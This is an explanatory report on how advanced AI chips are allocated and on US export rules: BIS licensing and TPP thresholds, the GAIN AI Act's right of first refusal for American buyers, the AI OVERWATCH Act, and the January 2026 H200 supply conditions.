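# Government rules on who gets AI chips first and what sellers and cloud providers must report

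## How AI chips are bought and sold, and where governments step in

Advanced AI chips are data center processors powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Companies install them by the thousand to train AI models and run those models for customers. A few firms design the chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. For several years buyers have wanted more chips than the industry could make. The chips are otherwise sold through private orders and promises, but governments, especially the US government, have responded to the shortage with rules on which buyers a seller must serve first and what chip makers and cloud providers must report about their sales and customers. Some of these rules are in force and others are only proposals.

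### From design file to rented hour

The Nvidia H200, a chip from late 2023, is a good example because US export rules mention it by name. Like every Nvidia chip, it starts as a design file. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel outlined how the design becomes hardware. Nvidia sends it to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, or company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC makes the logic die, the silicon that does the arithmetic, and packages it with fast memory from SK Hynix, Micron or Samsung. A server maker, also in Taiwan, then builds the finished chips into racks.

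Most of those racks go to cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power in their data centers. Patel said the five largest account for 60 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, answered that most of this capacity serves the cloud companies' outside customers, and Patel replied that those customers are mainly large AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not settle the point. Smaller users have little choice but to rent. A single chip costs more than $30,000, according to Fortune (2026). *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, describes startups and mid-sized companies that face high costs, opaque pricing and long waits for hardware.

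A shortage therefore produces a series of queues. Chip designers compete for TSMC's production lines, server makers and cloud providers for Nvidia's chips, and renters for machine time. Teams within companies compete for chips too. Fortune quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling dividing up chips there "pain and suffering", and found that Nvidia's own research teams run short. Most of the government rules on priority apply to the queue for finished chips.

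### Who decides which customer comes first

Nvidia decides who gets its chips first. According to Huang, it starts by collecting forecasts from customers, because chips and data centers both take a long time to build. He said customers get a place in line only when they submit a purchase order, and Nvidia then fills orders first in, first out. In the interview with Patel, he named one exception, which is that Nvidia may skip ahead to another customer to keep its own output moving if the next one's data center is not ready or some other component is missing. By his account, price doesn't affect who goes first, because Nvidia keeps to its quoted price when demand rises and never sells to the highest bidder.

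That is a reasonable way to run a queue, but it leaves Nvidia to judge who is ready, and Nvidia has a financial interest in some of the firms waiting. Patel cited reports that it had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI, up to $10 billion in Anthropic and $2 billion in CoreWeave, a younger cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips. Huang said that CoreWeave and two similar firms, Nscale and Nebius, would not exist or would not be where they are without Nvidia's support. When Patel suggested that Nvidia steers scarce chips toward such firms, Huang rejected the premise and said that Nvidia goes out of its way not to pick winners. Nothing in the interview contradicts this, but outsiders cannot check it.

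Some buyers see each chip they receive as an advantage over a rival who went without (Fortune, 2024). On an earnings call in February 2024, Huang assured customers, "We allocate fairly" (Fortune, 2024). He had a commercial reason to reassure them, because a customer who suspects favoritism may order more than it needs or turn to a competitor such as AMD (Fortune, 2024). Over-ordering also matters for regulation, because several of the proposed priority rules rely on order books to measure need, and over-ordering makes them a poor measure of it.

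Large cloud providers know more about Nvidia's chip supply than smaller buyers or the public do. Huang said on the same call that these providers know Nvidia's product plans, the timing of deliveries, the quantities and their allocation. Smaller buyers know their own contracts. A 2026 SiliconANGLE analysis advised companies to insist on multi-year allocation commitments and contracts that name quantities, arguing that certainty of supply is now worth more than a discount. The public sees totals, such as the almost $100 billion in commitments to buy manufacturing, memory and packaging that Patel pointed out in Nvidia's filings. That figure gives an idea of how much future supply Nvidia has secured, but it doesn't show where the supply will go.

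Outsiders can see even less of the foundry's queue. Huang said that Nvidia and TSMC, after nearly thirty years of business, have no legal contract and rely on trust and "rough justice". A regulator therefore could not consult an agreement between the two companies to find out whether chips for one country had displaced chips for another on TSMC's production lines.

### Export licenses and countries of concern

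*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard explanation for why governments intervene in chips, even though AI also depends on data and software. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that a seller can count and withhold from a buyer. A few companies also dominate several steps of the chip supply chain.

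The US government intervenes in AI chip sales mainly when the chips are exported. An export license is government permission to send a controlled product to a given buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and decides on license applications together with other agencies. BIS also maintains the Commerce Control List, which has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace. Advanced AI chips come under electronics, in entry 3A090. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the product's entry and its destination.

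BIS also announces in advance how it will treat each type of application. A "presumption of denial" means the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means BIS weighs the facts of the particular sale. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and comparable chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau, on several conditions, including a test of American supply. The change covers only exports from the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment before it leaves. An H200 that TSMC made in Taiwan therefore has to pass through the United States on its way to a Chinese buyer if the seller wants case-by-case review. At Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026, Huang said that the company had licenses for several Chinese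 customers, had received orders, and was restarting H200 production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (2026).

The strictest rules apply to countries of concern. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that would give American buyers first claim on chips otherwise bound for such countries, defines the term using two lists in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Belarus, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Venezuela. Country Group E contains Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, which the United States lists as supporters of terrorism or holds under a unilateral embargo. The bill adds Macau and Hong Kong by name. Membership of D:5 follows the State Department's notices on arms embargoes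 and is not chosen by BIS, so a change in foreign policy toward a country can alter the market for chips there without a change to the chip rules.

The January 2026 rule keeps the presumption of denial for a buyer outside China if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The presumption therefore still applies when a Chinese company orders through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

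### How the rules measure a chip

Export rules need some way to tell an advanced AI chip from an ordinary one. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can carry out, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third to the result, and AI models consist largely of these steps. The industry counts each step as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together.

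Manufacturers already count each step twice in their data sheets, so in practice a chip's TPP is its advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest of the results.

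There is one trap. Many data sheets give speeds "with sparsity", which means that the chip skips some of the zeros in the data and so appears to do twice the work. BIS counts the speed without this shortcut. For the H200, Nvidia (2023) gives a peak of 3,958 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) on 8-bit numbers, with a footnote that the figure assumes sparsity. The calculation is:

3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979

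1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figure gives the same result. The H200's 1,979 teraflops with sparsity is about 989.5 without, and multiplying that by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. This is roughly three quarters of the 21,000 below which the January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review. A reader who missed the footnote would multiply 1,979 by 16, get 31,664, and conclude that the chip was far above the threshold.

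AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, comes much closer to the limit. A chip must run below 2,625 teraflops on 8-bit numbers to keep its TPP under 21,000. AMD's published peak without sparsity is about 2,615, which gives a TPP of roughly 20,900. Such a thin margin suggests that BIS set the limit to fit the chip, although BIS does not say so in the rule.

TPP measures only arithmetic. A fast processor can sit idle while it waits for data from memory, so the 2026 rule also requires the chip's total memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory, to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia lists the H200's bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes (4,800 gigabytes) per second, so the chip passes this test too.

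The 21,000 line decides only how BIS treats an application. The line that decides whether a chip comes under the control in the first place is much lower. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in, and the H200 has more than three times that. Smaller chips can also come under control if they pack enough performance into their area, which BIS expresses as performance density:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

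The applicable area is the area of the logic dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 falls under the same entry as one with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and a further band covers chips with lower values. Without the density measure, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under 4,800, and leave the buyer to connect them. The H200 has a density of about 19, based on the die area of 814 square millimeters given in EvoKernel's database entry *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*.

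### Three kinds of rule

Bills often use the words "priority" and "transparency" together, which can obscure who would owe what to whom. A rule may set which buyers are served first, require reports to a government, or require disclosure to the public. These obligations have different purposes, and a law can impose one without the others.

Rules on which buyers get chips first usually aim to protect domestic supply, so that American customers do not wait while a seller ships to China. Supporters often cite fair access for small buyers, such as startups and universities, as a second aim, and the American Action Forum describes the GAIN AI Act as a response to both scarcity and unequal access. A preference for American buyers puts an American university ahead of a Chinese company but not ahead of Microsoft or Amazon, which are also American. A legislature that cared mostly about small buyers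 would have to rank American buyers against each other, which the Senate bill expressly does not let officials do.

Reporting rules give governments information about the queue for chips without changing its order. Their aim is mostly security. A rule in the Federal Register (2025), for example, requires foundries to report every quarter to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on advanced chips they make for certain designers. The foundry must give the designer's name, the chip models and the quantities, and answer know-your-customer questions, such as whether the designer lacks a website or is paying more than the market price. BIS wants to catch front companies that order chips for buyers who could not order them openly. The reports leave out chips for a list of approved designers that includes Nvidia and AMD, so BIS learns little from them about how the largest sellers divide their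 output.

Sastry and colleagues distinguish these functions as "allocation" and "visibility", and add a third, "enforcement", which means making sure people obey the restrictions. The functions support each other. BIS cannot enforce a supply condition without figures, so the January 2026 rule requires an exporter to state how many units of the chip it has shipped to customers in the United States. Sastry and colleagues warn that reporting can leak commercially sensitive information, a risk that grows with the number of people who see the reports.

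The established form of public disclosure exists to protect investors. A listed company must tell shareholders about commitments and risks that could affect the value of their shares, which is why Nvidia's purchase commitments are public. Public notice can also help buyers. Under the Senate bill, a seller would have to announce that chips were available before exporting them to a country of concern, so American companies could learn of the chips and ask for them. The seller would not have to publish customers' names, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices.

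## The right of first refusal for American buyers

A right of first refusal lets one group of buyers buy goods before the owner may sell them to anyone else. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would give American buyers this right over advanced AI chips that a seller wants to send to a country of concern. Congress has not enacted it. The Senate passed a version in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final bill.

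Two standalone bills from the same autumn set out the right of first refusal most fully. Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced the House bill, H.R. 5885, on October 31. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Senate bill, S. 3150, on November 6 with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and four other senators. The bills share a name and most of their content, but a few differences in wording would change who gets chips.

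### Which chips and buyers the act covers

Both bills cover everything under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, everything under 4A090 (the matching entry for computers that contain such chips), and any product that is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". They also cover a chip outside those entries if it crosses one of several thresholds. Most of these repeat the TPP and performance density tests of the export rules. The rest concern data transfer speed. A chip is covered, however slow its arithmetic, if it exchanges 1,400 gigabytes per second with its memory, 1,100 with other chips, or 1,700 with the two combined.

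The memory test matters because of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) lists the H20 among the chips the act would catch because of its memory bandwidth. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the act as an attempt to deal with President Trump's decision to allow H20 exports after first planning to block them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, objects in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* that the act would reach even older processors. The act would do so by design. Its sponsors assume that any chip made for China, old or new, takes up factory capacity that could serve Americans.

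Both bills exclude chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as ordinary gaming processors. Selling a covered chip requires a license if the buyer is located in a country of concern or, as under the January 2026 rule, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered there.

### What the seller must certify

The seller would have to include a certification in its license application, and before certifying, it would have to give public notice that the chips are available. American buyers would then have a set period to request some or all of them. A buyer that does so would get preference over the foreign customer if it takes "material steps" to complete the purchase within 15 business days of its request. Neither bill defines "material steps." A deposit or a signed contract would be the obvious candidates, but BIS would have to define the term in regulations.

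The seller must also certify that it has no backlog of American orders, and that it cannot reasonably foresee the sale causing one, or reducing production for American customers, in the following 12 months. It must certify that it is not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

A backlog here means a documented order, such as a purchase order or a contract, that the seller has not filled or will not be able to fill within "commercially standard" production and delivery times. This is much narrower than unmet demand. It excludes companies that want chips but have never ordered any and, on the natural reading, orders that are still within their normal delivery time. Neither bill sets a minimum size, so a single late order counts as a backlog.

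BIS must deny any application that lacks the certification. This duty doesn't extend to false certifications, but both bills direct BIS to write penalties for misrepresentation and for concealing material facts. A complete certification doesn't entitle the seller to a license, because neither bill stops BIS from refusing the sale on security grounds.

| | Senate bill (S. 3150) | House bill (H.R. 5885) |
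|---|---|---|
| Public notice period | 15 business days | 15 days |
| Terms the American buyer must accept | None stated | The terms on which the seller offers the chips |
| Time to take material steps | 15 business days from the request | Same |
| Chips that count toward a backlog | The same chip, or a comparable one with a similar production process, infrastructure or supply | The same chip or a "comparable" one, with no definition |
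| 12-month forecast | No backlog and no cut in "critical production capacity" | No backlog and no cut in production line capacity |
| Better terms for foreign buyers | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Missing certification | BIS must deny the license | Same |
| Officials choosing among American buyers | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Commercial secrets | Seller need not publish customers, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices | No clause |
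| Chips made only for internal use | Exempt from the certification rules | No exemption |
| Deadline for BIS regulations | 90 days | 120 days |
| Earliest date for BIS to add chip thresholds | After 36 months | After 24 months |

The row on terms is the most important for buyers. Under the House bill, an American company can take the chips only "on the terms" the seller has offered, so it cannot use its priority to bargain the price down. The Senate bill has no such phrase, so an American buyer could request chips, offer less than the Chinese customer had agreed to pay, and argue that it still deserved preference. BIS must write conditions for going ahead with the export when an American request "was not made in good faith". It could probably use them to block an absurdly low bid, but an offer five percent below the Chinese price is harder to call bad faith.

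The first U.S. Senate draft, from September 2025, required the seller to publish the price and quantity of the planned sale. American buyers had to meet those terms, although they could take a smaller quantity. The November bill dropped both the published price and the duty to match it. Dropping the duty may have been a side effect of the effort to protect secrets, since buyers can hardly match a price they cannot see. The House bill keeps the duty and leaves BIS to decide what information the seller must make available.

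Neither bill lets officials rank American buyers, so if three American companies each asked for 6,000 chips from a lot of 10,000, the seller would decide whose orders to fill. The September draft required BIS to write procedures for handling multiple requests and to let small buyers combine their orders to match the full quantity on offer. It also called for an online portal where American buyers could see planned sales and submit requests. Neither standalone bill requires any of this, which is a loss for the startups and universities that the draft names as its beneficiaries.

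The Senate exemption covers products "designed and manufactured exclusively for internal use", so it would matter mostly to companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design their own processors. It is unclear whether a chip still qualifies if a cloud provider keeps it in its own building but rents it to customers.

### An offer of 10,000 chips

Suppose a seller agrees to supply 10,000 data center chips to a company in China. An American startup wants 2,000 of them. An American university is waiting for 100 chips of a different data center model, made by a similar process on the same production lines. The university's order is a month past the seller's normal delivery time.

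After publishing its notice, the seller must wait 15 business days, or three weeks, under the Senate bill and 15 days under the House bill. The startup sends its request on the tenth day, which is early enough under either bill. Under the House bill, it must also accept the terms on offer. Under either bill, it then has 15 business days to take material steps. A buyer that sent its request on the last day of the notice period could hold up the chips for a total of about six weeks under the Senate bill and five under the House bill.

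If the startup pays in time, it gets its 2,000 chips and 8,000 remain for the Chinese company. If it doesn't, the seller may go ahead with the sale of all 10,000 to the Chinese company, under whatever conditions BIS has set for abandoned requests. So far, the right of first refusal has reduced the Chinese company's order by at most a fifth.

The university's overdue order for 100 chips is a bigger problem. Under the Senate bill it is a backlog for a comparable product that shares the seller's production process, so the seller cannot truthfully certify that it has no backlog. Without that certification BIS must deny the license, and the Chinese company gets no chips. The result might be different under the House bill, which also counts backlogs for a "comparable" chip but would leave BIS to decide whether that means comparable in performance or in how the factory makes it. If BIS looked at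 performance and the university had ordered a much faster chip, the university's order would not block the license.

Nvidia has publicly argued that the H20 is categorically different from the advanced chips it sells to American companies and that selling the H20 does not affect their supply, according to Transformer. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, replied that the chips have the same components and come from the same factories, so Nvidia could make more of the advanced ones instead. The Senate's definition adopts McGrail's view, while the House wording leaves room for Nvidia's.

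If the university's order were instead recent, with months of normal delivery time left, there would be no current backlog and the 12-month forecast would become the test. The forecast covers the "production and export" of the chips, so the outcome depends largely on whether they have already been made. If the 8,000 chips are already in a warehouse, sending them abroad is unlikely to make the university wait longer. If TSMC has yet to make them, they will occupy production lines that could have served American customers, and the seller will find it much harder to sign the forecast. The pricing condition could also stop the sale, for instance if the Chinese company had negotiated a discount that the seller refused to American buyers of similar size.

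The seller can resolve the overdue order by delivering the university's 100 chips, and then certify that it has no backlog. This is presumably what the sponsors want, and filling one small order is little burden. But when demand exceeds supply for years, new orders become overdue as fast as the seller fills old ones, so the no-backlog condition works as an export ban that lasts as long as the shortage.

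It is also open to abuse. Both bills accept a purchase order as documentation without an "enforceable contract", and a buyer can issue a purchase order on its own. Someone who wanted to stop exports to China could create a backlog by ordering more chips than the seller could deliver. The good-faith rule might not protect the seller, because it covers requests made under the right of first refusal, not the older orders that make up a backlog. BIS could fix this in its regulations, but neither bill requires it to.

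### The exemption for trusted United States persons

Both bills would also exempt a "trusted United States person" from the existing license requirement for sending covered chips abroad, as long as the destination is not a country of concern and the chips stay under that person's ownership and control once in operation. The September draft did not include this exemption.

Large cloud companies would gain the most. When an American provider builds a data center in a country where BIS requires a license, it has to wait for approval before it can install the chips. As a trusted person, it would qualify once and could then ship chips without waiting for approval each time, subject to yearly checks. This would help a company building in several countries at once much more than a startup that rents its computing power and ships nothing.

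BIS would set the standards for qualifying, but the bills specify some of them. The company must have physical and digital security against theft and diversion, and it must pass an annual audit or attest that it complies. Entities from countries of concern may hold no more than 10 percent of its ultimate ownership. The Senate bill adds a preference for buying chips and components from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking.

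The company must also keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The bills measure this in total TPP and not in number of chips, which makes newer chips count for more. Tom's Hardware gives Nvidia's B300 a TPP of 60,000, nearly four times the H200's 15,832. A provider that installed 10,000 B300s abroad would therefore have placed 600 million of TPP outside the country, and would need at least as much at home:

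600,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 37,900 H200s

The largest American providers could easily meet such a ratio if they kept building at home, but a younger company whose first big project was overseas could not.

The drafting is rough in places. The House bill waives the license requirements in sections 742.6 and 744.23 of the export regulations, while the Senate bill names sections 742.4 and 744.23. Section 742.6 contains the regional stability controls that apply to chips under 3A090, so the Senate exemption might have left the main license requirement in place. The 10 percent limit on foreign ownership is ambiguous, because it could apply to each foreign holder or to all of them combined.

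A more serious gap is that the exemption depends on who owns and controls the hardware, and neither bill mentions the customers who rent it. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips might still rent them by the hour in a trusted provider's data center in a third country. Banks's 2026 bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), keeps the exemption and fixes much of this. It cites section 742.6, makes the ownership limit "aggregate", and requires trusted companies to adopt standards for remote access and know-your-customer checks. It also extends the exemption to chips held by a trusted company's subsidiaries.

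### Objections to the drafting

*Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings, gives the most detailed criticism of the wording. It came out in December 2025, after both standalone bills, so it addresses the later text. Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, but Microsoft supported the act, so its money is unlikely to explain the criticism.

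Brookings objects that "commercially standard" delivery times are a matter of opinion. A cautious company might quote long delivery times, and a regulator who thinks the standard is shorter might then find a backlog that the company didn't think it had. The bills do not specify whether the standard is the seller's own record, the industry average, or the pace of deliveries before the shortage. BIS must write guidance on when an export would create a backlog, but the bills do not expressly require that guidance to cover what counts as standard.

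The vagueness could just as easily help sellers. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst whom Transformer cites, argues that waits of several months may be normal for advanced processors. If he is right, those waits are the commercial standard, and an order that takes nine months is on time. A long shortage would gradually lengthen the standard wait until hardly any order counted as late, and sellers could certify that they had no backlog while American buyers waited most of a year. The sponsors' definition may not count the very waits they complained about in their September draft, which said Americans must "wait many months, if not longer" for chips.

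Brookings also warns that a seller may honestly foresee no backlog, but the market may then change and a regulator may decide in hindsight that the company should have known. This objection has less force against the standalone bills than against the September draft, which required the seller to certify that it "cannot foresee" a backlog, with no time limit. The bills add "reasonably", limit the forecast to 12 months, and tie it to material information the seller had at the time. A wrong forecast is not in itself a misrepresentation. But someone at BIS would still have to judge afterwards what was reasonable, and sellers would be right to worry about that.

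Both bills count a company's disclosures to investors as information known to the seller, so those disclosures would become evidence. Transformer reports that Jensen Huang said on a 2025 earnings call, "The buzz is, everything is sold out". Nvidia later distinguished between sales of its chips and rentals in the cloud. If the act had been in force, Nvidia would have needed to make that distinction convincingly before certifying anything about the next 12 months.

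Brookings also points out that a backlog can arise for reasons beyond the seller's control, such as trouble at an outside factory. The 12-month forecast covers only backlogs that would result from the sale itself, so a later fire at TSMC would not make an honest forecast false. But the condition on current backlogs applies whatever the cause, so if a fire has already delayed American orders, the seller cannot certify, even if it was not at fault. This is harsh on the seller but consistent with the aim of putting American customers first when chips run short.

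One objection to a right of first refusal is that it disturbs the bargaining between sellers and foreign buyers, and redrafting the rule would not remove this objection. A Chinese buyer would negotiate knowing that Americans could take the chips at the last moment, and Brookings expects this to push down the price of American chips. The right is meant to affect foreign buyers, so the disagreement is about whether the benefit to American buyers justifies the disruption.

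The sponsors have mostly replied by restating their aim. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that Banks called the act "very simple" on Steve Bannon's podcast in September 2025 and said it would stop exports to adversaries while there was "a backlog or demand" for the chips at home. The later bills are narrower than that description because they count demand only if it is a documented order or a request made during the notice period. The redrafting between September and November was a better reply, since it added a definition of backlog and narrowed the forecast.

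### The defense bill and the lobbying

Banks and Warren filed their first version on September 2, 2025, as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy. Congress passes one every year, so sponsors like to attach measures that might never get their own vote. Moolenaar submitted a counterpart amendment to the House Rules Committee (2025), but it never reached the House floor.

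The amendment that Banks and Warren filed applied the right of first refusal only to sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and to countries that American intelligence believed were hosting, or meant to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility. It required a license for exports to much of the world, but exempted three groups of countries that include most of America's close allies. Its TPP threshold of 4,800 appeared in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force. Tom's Hardware reported broader terms for the Senate draft, saying it would put American buyers ahead of all foreign ones, including those in Britain and Europe, and would ban exports of any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

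More than one draft may have circulated. Tom's Hardware lists a condition, absent from the filed amendment, that would bar foreign buyers from using the chips to undercut American competitors outside their home market. A legal summary on Mondaq includes a similar condition in its account of the text the Senate passed. *House/Senate Advance AI Provisions Via NDAA, Kicking Off Conference Process* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the same text without mentioning it.

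Nvidia attacked the proposal within days, telling Tom's Hardware that its foreign sales "do not deprive U.S. customers of anything". It compared the act to the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip controls that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration later scrapped. CSIS drew the same comparison. The comparison partly fits the September draft, which has a broad license requirement, but fits the standalone bills poorly because they add a license requirement only for buyers tied to countries of concern.

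The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chip companies' trade group, asked Congress on September 5 to leave the act out of the defense bill, warning that compliance would "indefinitely pause legitimate global commerce". The notice period alone would delay sales by only weeks, but the no-backlog condition could block sales to the countries it covers for as long as chips were short. Four days later Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, sent the Senate's leaders a letter from supporters describing the act as "pragmatic" and "pro-innovation". Microsoft also supported the act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Microsoft buys huge numbers of chips and would benefit from the exemption for trusted persons in the later bills.

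Transformer found no formal public statement on the act from any of the main AI developers, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supports export controls. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who was lobbying for the act, said that a company that needs Nvidia's chips does not want to speak out because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line." MacKenzie gave no example of this happening. But the fear is plausible when one seller controls the queue, so the companies' silence is not good evidence that they opposed priority for American buyers or did not need it.

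The White House was a more powerful opponent. In late September its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, urged senators to remove the act, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). Sacks argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) explains that the administration also feared the act would conflict with its recent chip deals with China and its plan to flood world markets with American technology.

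The Senate kept the act anyway. Its backers included Roger Wicker and Jack Reed, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and it went into a package of supposedly noncontroversial amendments. The Senate passed the defense bill 77 to 20 on October 9, but senators were voting on all of defense policy, so the margin is weak evidence of support for the act. MacKenzie pointed out in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* that Nvidia was then developing the B30A, a chip for China more powerful than the H20.

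The House had already passed its own defense bill on September 10 without the act, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to include it. By early December, Nextgov/FCW's sources expected them to leave it out, and they did. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the removal to lobbying that Nvidia led and the White House backed.

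### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Parts of the idea soon returned in BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200, which has its own supply condition. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) credits the GAIN AI Act with supplying the rule's core principles. In April 2026, Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which takes a different approach to the same problem.

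Under the U.S. Senate text of that bill, American buyers would get no public notice and no right to step into a sale. At least 30 days before approving a license for a country of concern, BIS, rather than the seller, would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not harm the availability of chips for Americans, including major components such as high-bandwidth memory. The certification would have to include BIS's analysis. This avoids some of the GAIN AI Act's drafting problems because companies would not have to predict their backlogs, but it also removes the startup's chance to claim 2,000 chips from a Chinese order.

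The April bill would require BIS to refuse every license, regardless of supply, for chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more and for many less powerful chips that first went on sale after January 1, 2026. Representative Brian Mast's June version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would also let Congress block an individual sale of weaker chips by passing a joint resolution within 30 days of the certification. By July the act was in the Senate's new defense bill. A press report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) described significant opposition in the tech industry and a compromise that cut the ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months.

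This time the measure survived the negotiations in which its predecessor was dropped. In early December lawmakers questioned Huang at a Senate hearing about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, and support for tighter controls grew. On December 9, 2026, The Business Times reported that the AI OVERWATCH Act was in the House's final version of the defense bill and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

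## The domestic supply test in export licenses

In January 2026, after Congress had left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense bill, the Trump administration made domestic supply a condition of licensing some chip exports to China. President Trump had announced on December 8, 2025, that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers" in China for a 25 percent surcharge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the decision into a rule without seeking public comment, as export control law allows, and the rule took effect on January 15, 2026. The law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that a tariff took effect the same day. The chips must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can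 use the tariff to collect its 25 percent.

The rule protects American buyers through promises that the exporter makes to BIS. Three of the nine promises in paragraph (dd)(1) concern supply: the exporter will not delay American orders, divert factory capacity, or sell more than half as much to China as to American buyers. An application gets case-by-case review if the exporter certifies all nine promises or commits to submitting the certification before the chips leave the country, though BIS may still refuse the sale. Otherwise, the application faces the presumption of denial.

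### American orders and factory capacity

The exporter first reports how many units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there. This figure is the basis for the cap. The exporter also gives the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, peak power consumption and the speed of its links to other chips, and explains any change in these specifications since the model's launch. This makes it harder to sell China a faster chip under an old name.

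The exporter certifies, with supporting data, that it will not fill the Chinese order if doing so would delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States for use there. This promise covers orders for any of the exporter's "advanced-node integrated circuits", the export rules' term for chips made with newer manufacturing processes. An H200 shipment that delayed an American order for Nvidia's latest processor would break it. Read literally, the promise would also rule out an AMD shipment that delayed an American order for ordinary laptop processors, since AMD has those made with newer processes too.

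The promise also continues after BIS grants the license. It covers whether the exporter will fill the order, so having no backlog on the day of the application is not enough. But the rule measures delay against "normal lead times" without defining them. Critics found the same weakness in the GAIN AI Act's "commercially standard" delivery times.

Factory capacity is harder to certify. The exporter must state that foundries will not make the chips for China with capacity they would otherwise have used for similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. Nvidia can say what it would have done with its own share of TSMC's production lines, but the rule refers to "global foundry capacity" and doesn't limit the promise to the exporter's own products. Nvidia has no reliable way to know whether TSMC would have given the same slots to AMD or Google. Without a contract between Nvidia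 and TSMC, there may also be few documents to check.

Selling H200s that Nvidia already has in inventory takes no new manufacturing capacity from anyone. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts that inventory at about 700,000 chips. Making more H200s does take capacity, and Huang said in 2026 that Nvidia was restarting production. To certify the new chips honestly, Nvidia would need reason to believe that the production lines would not otherwise have made chips for Americans.

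The capacity clause also does not cover the high-bandwidth memory packaged with AI chips, which comes from memory makers, not foundries. A Chinese order could use up scarce memory that another American chip designer needed, and the exporter could still certify truthfully as long as its own American customers got their chips on time.

### The 50 percent cap

The cap limits what an exporter may send to China and Macau to half of what it has shipped for use in the United States:

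**Maximum for China and Macau = 0.5 × total shipped for US use since launch**

If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 units of a chip for American use, it could send 200,000 to China. China would then receive one third of the combined 600,000, not one half. Chips that an American cloud provider installs in Malaysia do not increase the allowance, because they are not for use in the United States.

Formally the rule counts TPP and not units. For a single model this makes no difference, since every chip has the same TPP:

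400,000 × 15,832 = 6,332,800,000

6,332,800,000 ÷ 2 = 3,166,400,000

3,166,400,000 ÷ 15,832 = 200,000

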